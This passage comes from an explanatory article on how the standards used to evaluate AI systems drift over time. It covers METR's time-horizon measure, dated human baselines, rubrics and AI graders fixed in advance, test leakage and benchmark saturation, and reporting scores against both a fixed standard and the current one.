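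where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length h. If b is 1 and h is four hours, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person one hour.

A horizon in hours is easier to interpret than a score on a benchmark, and it doesn't rise or fall with users' moods. But it depends on how long the tasks take people, which gets harder to measure as AI improves. For Time Horizon 1.1, the revised measure, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were all 50% too high, a reported horizon of 12 hours should be 8. METR also describes its margins of error as very wide and is adding more long tasks so that the set remains hard enough to measure new models.

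The tasks have also changed. In the first version, from March 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR found that this trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. It did not test models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so to show the whole period it has to join old estimates for early models to new estimates for later ones.

A mechanical test can also apply the wrong standard consistently. In the comparison of two versions of GPT-4, the later one wrote more correct code but failed the test far more often because it added formatting marks. Anyone who read the result as a measure of programming ability would have wrongly concluded that the later version was the worse programmer.

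### Human baselines with a date and a description

A claim that AI has reached "human level" leaves out which humans, when, and under what conditions. In the study of questions about images, seven AI models were above or below human level depending on how researchers tested people. Evaluators can fix this by publishing the conditions with the score, in line with the STREAM reporting standard.

Because people's abilities change too, the record should also include the test date and the tools people could use. The claim that a system "beat 40 unaided radiologists tested in March 2025" stays true, but "beats radiologists" can become false if radiologists improve, or look more impressive than it should if they get out of practice. METR's second trial shows why recording the tools matters, since many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Researchers who want an unaided baseline may have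 to collect it before AI becomes routine in the field.

Saving people's work as well as their scores helps keep the standard fixed. If researchers save 200 human-written reports, judges in a later year can grade them alongside new AI reports without knowing which is which. Any change in the judges' strictness then affects both sets, and only changes in human ability since the human reports were written remain unmeasured.

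### Rubrics and graders fixed in advance

Evaluators can also write down what counts as a pass before they see any results. This prevents them from choosing a threshold that suits the outcome, and it gives later judges a more definite standard than "good".

*Rethinking MUSHRA* tested a detailed scoresheet for synthetic speech. Listeners counted faults such as mispronunciations, skipped words and unnatural pauses, rated qualities such as liveliness, and used a formula to combine these into one score. The spread of scores was 43% smaller in Hindi and 53% smaller in Tamil than in the ordinary test. Only 20 people per language used the scoresheet, and part of the agreement must come from everyone using the same formula. The scoresheet also raised the average scores, with the best Hindi voice going from 67.7 to 75.6, so a company that switched to it partway through a series of tests would see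 higher scores even if its product had not improved.

People can change how they read a rubric even when its wording stays the same. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, practitioners reinterpreted their own criteria once they saw more outputs. It would help to save a few examples that just pass and a few that just fail, and include them in later evaluations. If later judges fail the ones that should pass or pass the ones that should fail, the reading of the rubric has changed.

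An AI grader's standard stays fixed as long as the model is frozen and its instructions don't change. If the developer keeps updating the model, its standard can shift, as a human judge's can. Models with published weights are safest because evaluators can keep their own copy, whereas a company can withdraw a dated release that it hosts. When evaluators have to change graders, they can run the old and new ones on the same saved answers and measure the difference.

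A frozen grader always gives the same file the same score, but its scores can become inaccurate when the kind of material it grades changes. For example, speech researchers use AI models to predict the mean opinion score (MOS) that human listeners would give a recording. According to *Position*, these predictions get much worse on kinds of speech that were not in the models' training data, and they usually come without a margin of error. One popular predictor was trained on recordings processed by noise-removal software, but researchers often use it to grade synthetic speech.

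### How fixed standards wear out

Any item that evaluators reuse can leak. Once a test question or saved answer is public, developers may train on it, deliberately or not. ARC Prize suspected this had happened when Gemini's output correctly referred to the colours used in ARC puzzles. Higher scores then reflect memory, and the error carries over into the model's overall rating on a linked index. Keeping items secret slows leaks but stops outsiders from checking the items. Evaluators can check for leaks by writing new questions that people find about as hard as the old ones. A model that does much better on the old set was probably trained on it.

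Tests also become too easy. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI benchmark is useful for one to three years before the best models all score near the top. A fixed reference model can likewise score too close to the bottom to measure drift. If users already reject a 2023 chatbot 97% of the time, its rejection rate can rise by at most 3 percentage points, however strict they become. Subtracting that rise from a newer model's rejection rate would leave almost all the drift in place.

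An old reference can also become unrepresentative while its score can still rise or fall. Early chatbots made errors that current ones rarely make, so a growing dislike of those errors would lower the reference's score but not the product's. Users may also recognise an old chatbot by its style and rate it lower because it is old.

Evaluators can replace items in stages, keeping the old reference for a while alongside the new one. They can then measure how the two differ and adjust later scores to continue the series. Each change adds some error, though. If four changes each have an independent margin of error of 2 points, the combined margin is 4 points. A comparison between 2023 and 2030 would therefore be less certain than one between neighbouring years, and publishing only the adjusted scores would hide this.

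### When drift is worth keeping

People may reject answers they once accepted because they now need more from AI, and all these methods would correct for that change as if it were an error. A chatbot that drafted a decent email was useful when people asked for emails. If they now ask it to run a project for a week, the email standard is the wrong one, and a company that kept reporting steady scores on it would mislead its customers and possibly itself.

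Chen and colleagues accept this point and suggest that platforms report two measures, one at a fixed standard and one at the current standard. In the example at the start of this section, the company would report that users now reject 24% of its answers but would have rejected about 16% by last year's standard. The 16% figure is good news for the engineers who worked on the product, but the 24% figure is a better guide to how many customers may leave.

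Two figures don't show why the standard moved. Users might have harder jobs to do, be bored with a familiar product, or have become better at finding mistakes. The last possibility is a problem for the fixed standard, because if last year's users rejected fewer answers partly because they missed false statements, keeping their standard would preserve that error. Evaluators could partly separate these causes by asking users what they were trying to do and checking whether they notice planted mistakes.

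The right figure depends on the decision. A company needs the fixed standard to find out whether an update damaged a product, and the current one to decide whether the product is good enough to sell. A hospital deciding whether to trust a system with drug doses should use neither, since both measure how satisfied people are. It needs the system's measured error rate and a limit that it set in advance based on the harm an error would do.

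Training labels from different years can also reflect different standards. A developer could give newer labels more weight to satisfy today's users. To find out whether training is working, though, the developer should have today's judges regrade the old model's saved answers alongside the new model's. The judges then apply the same standard to both sets, and that standard can be better than the one the developer started with.
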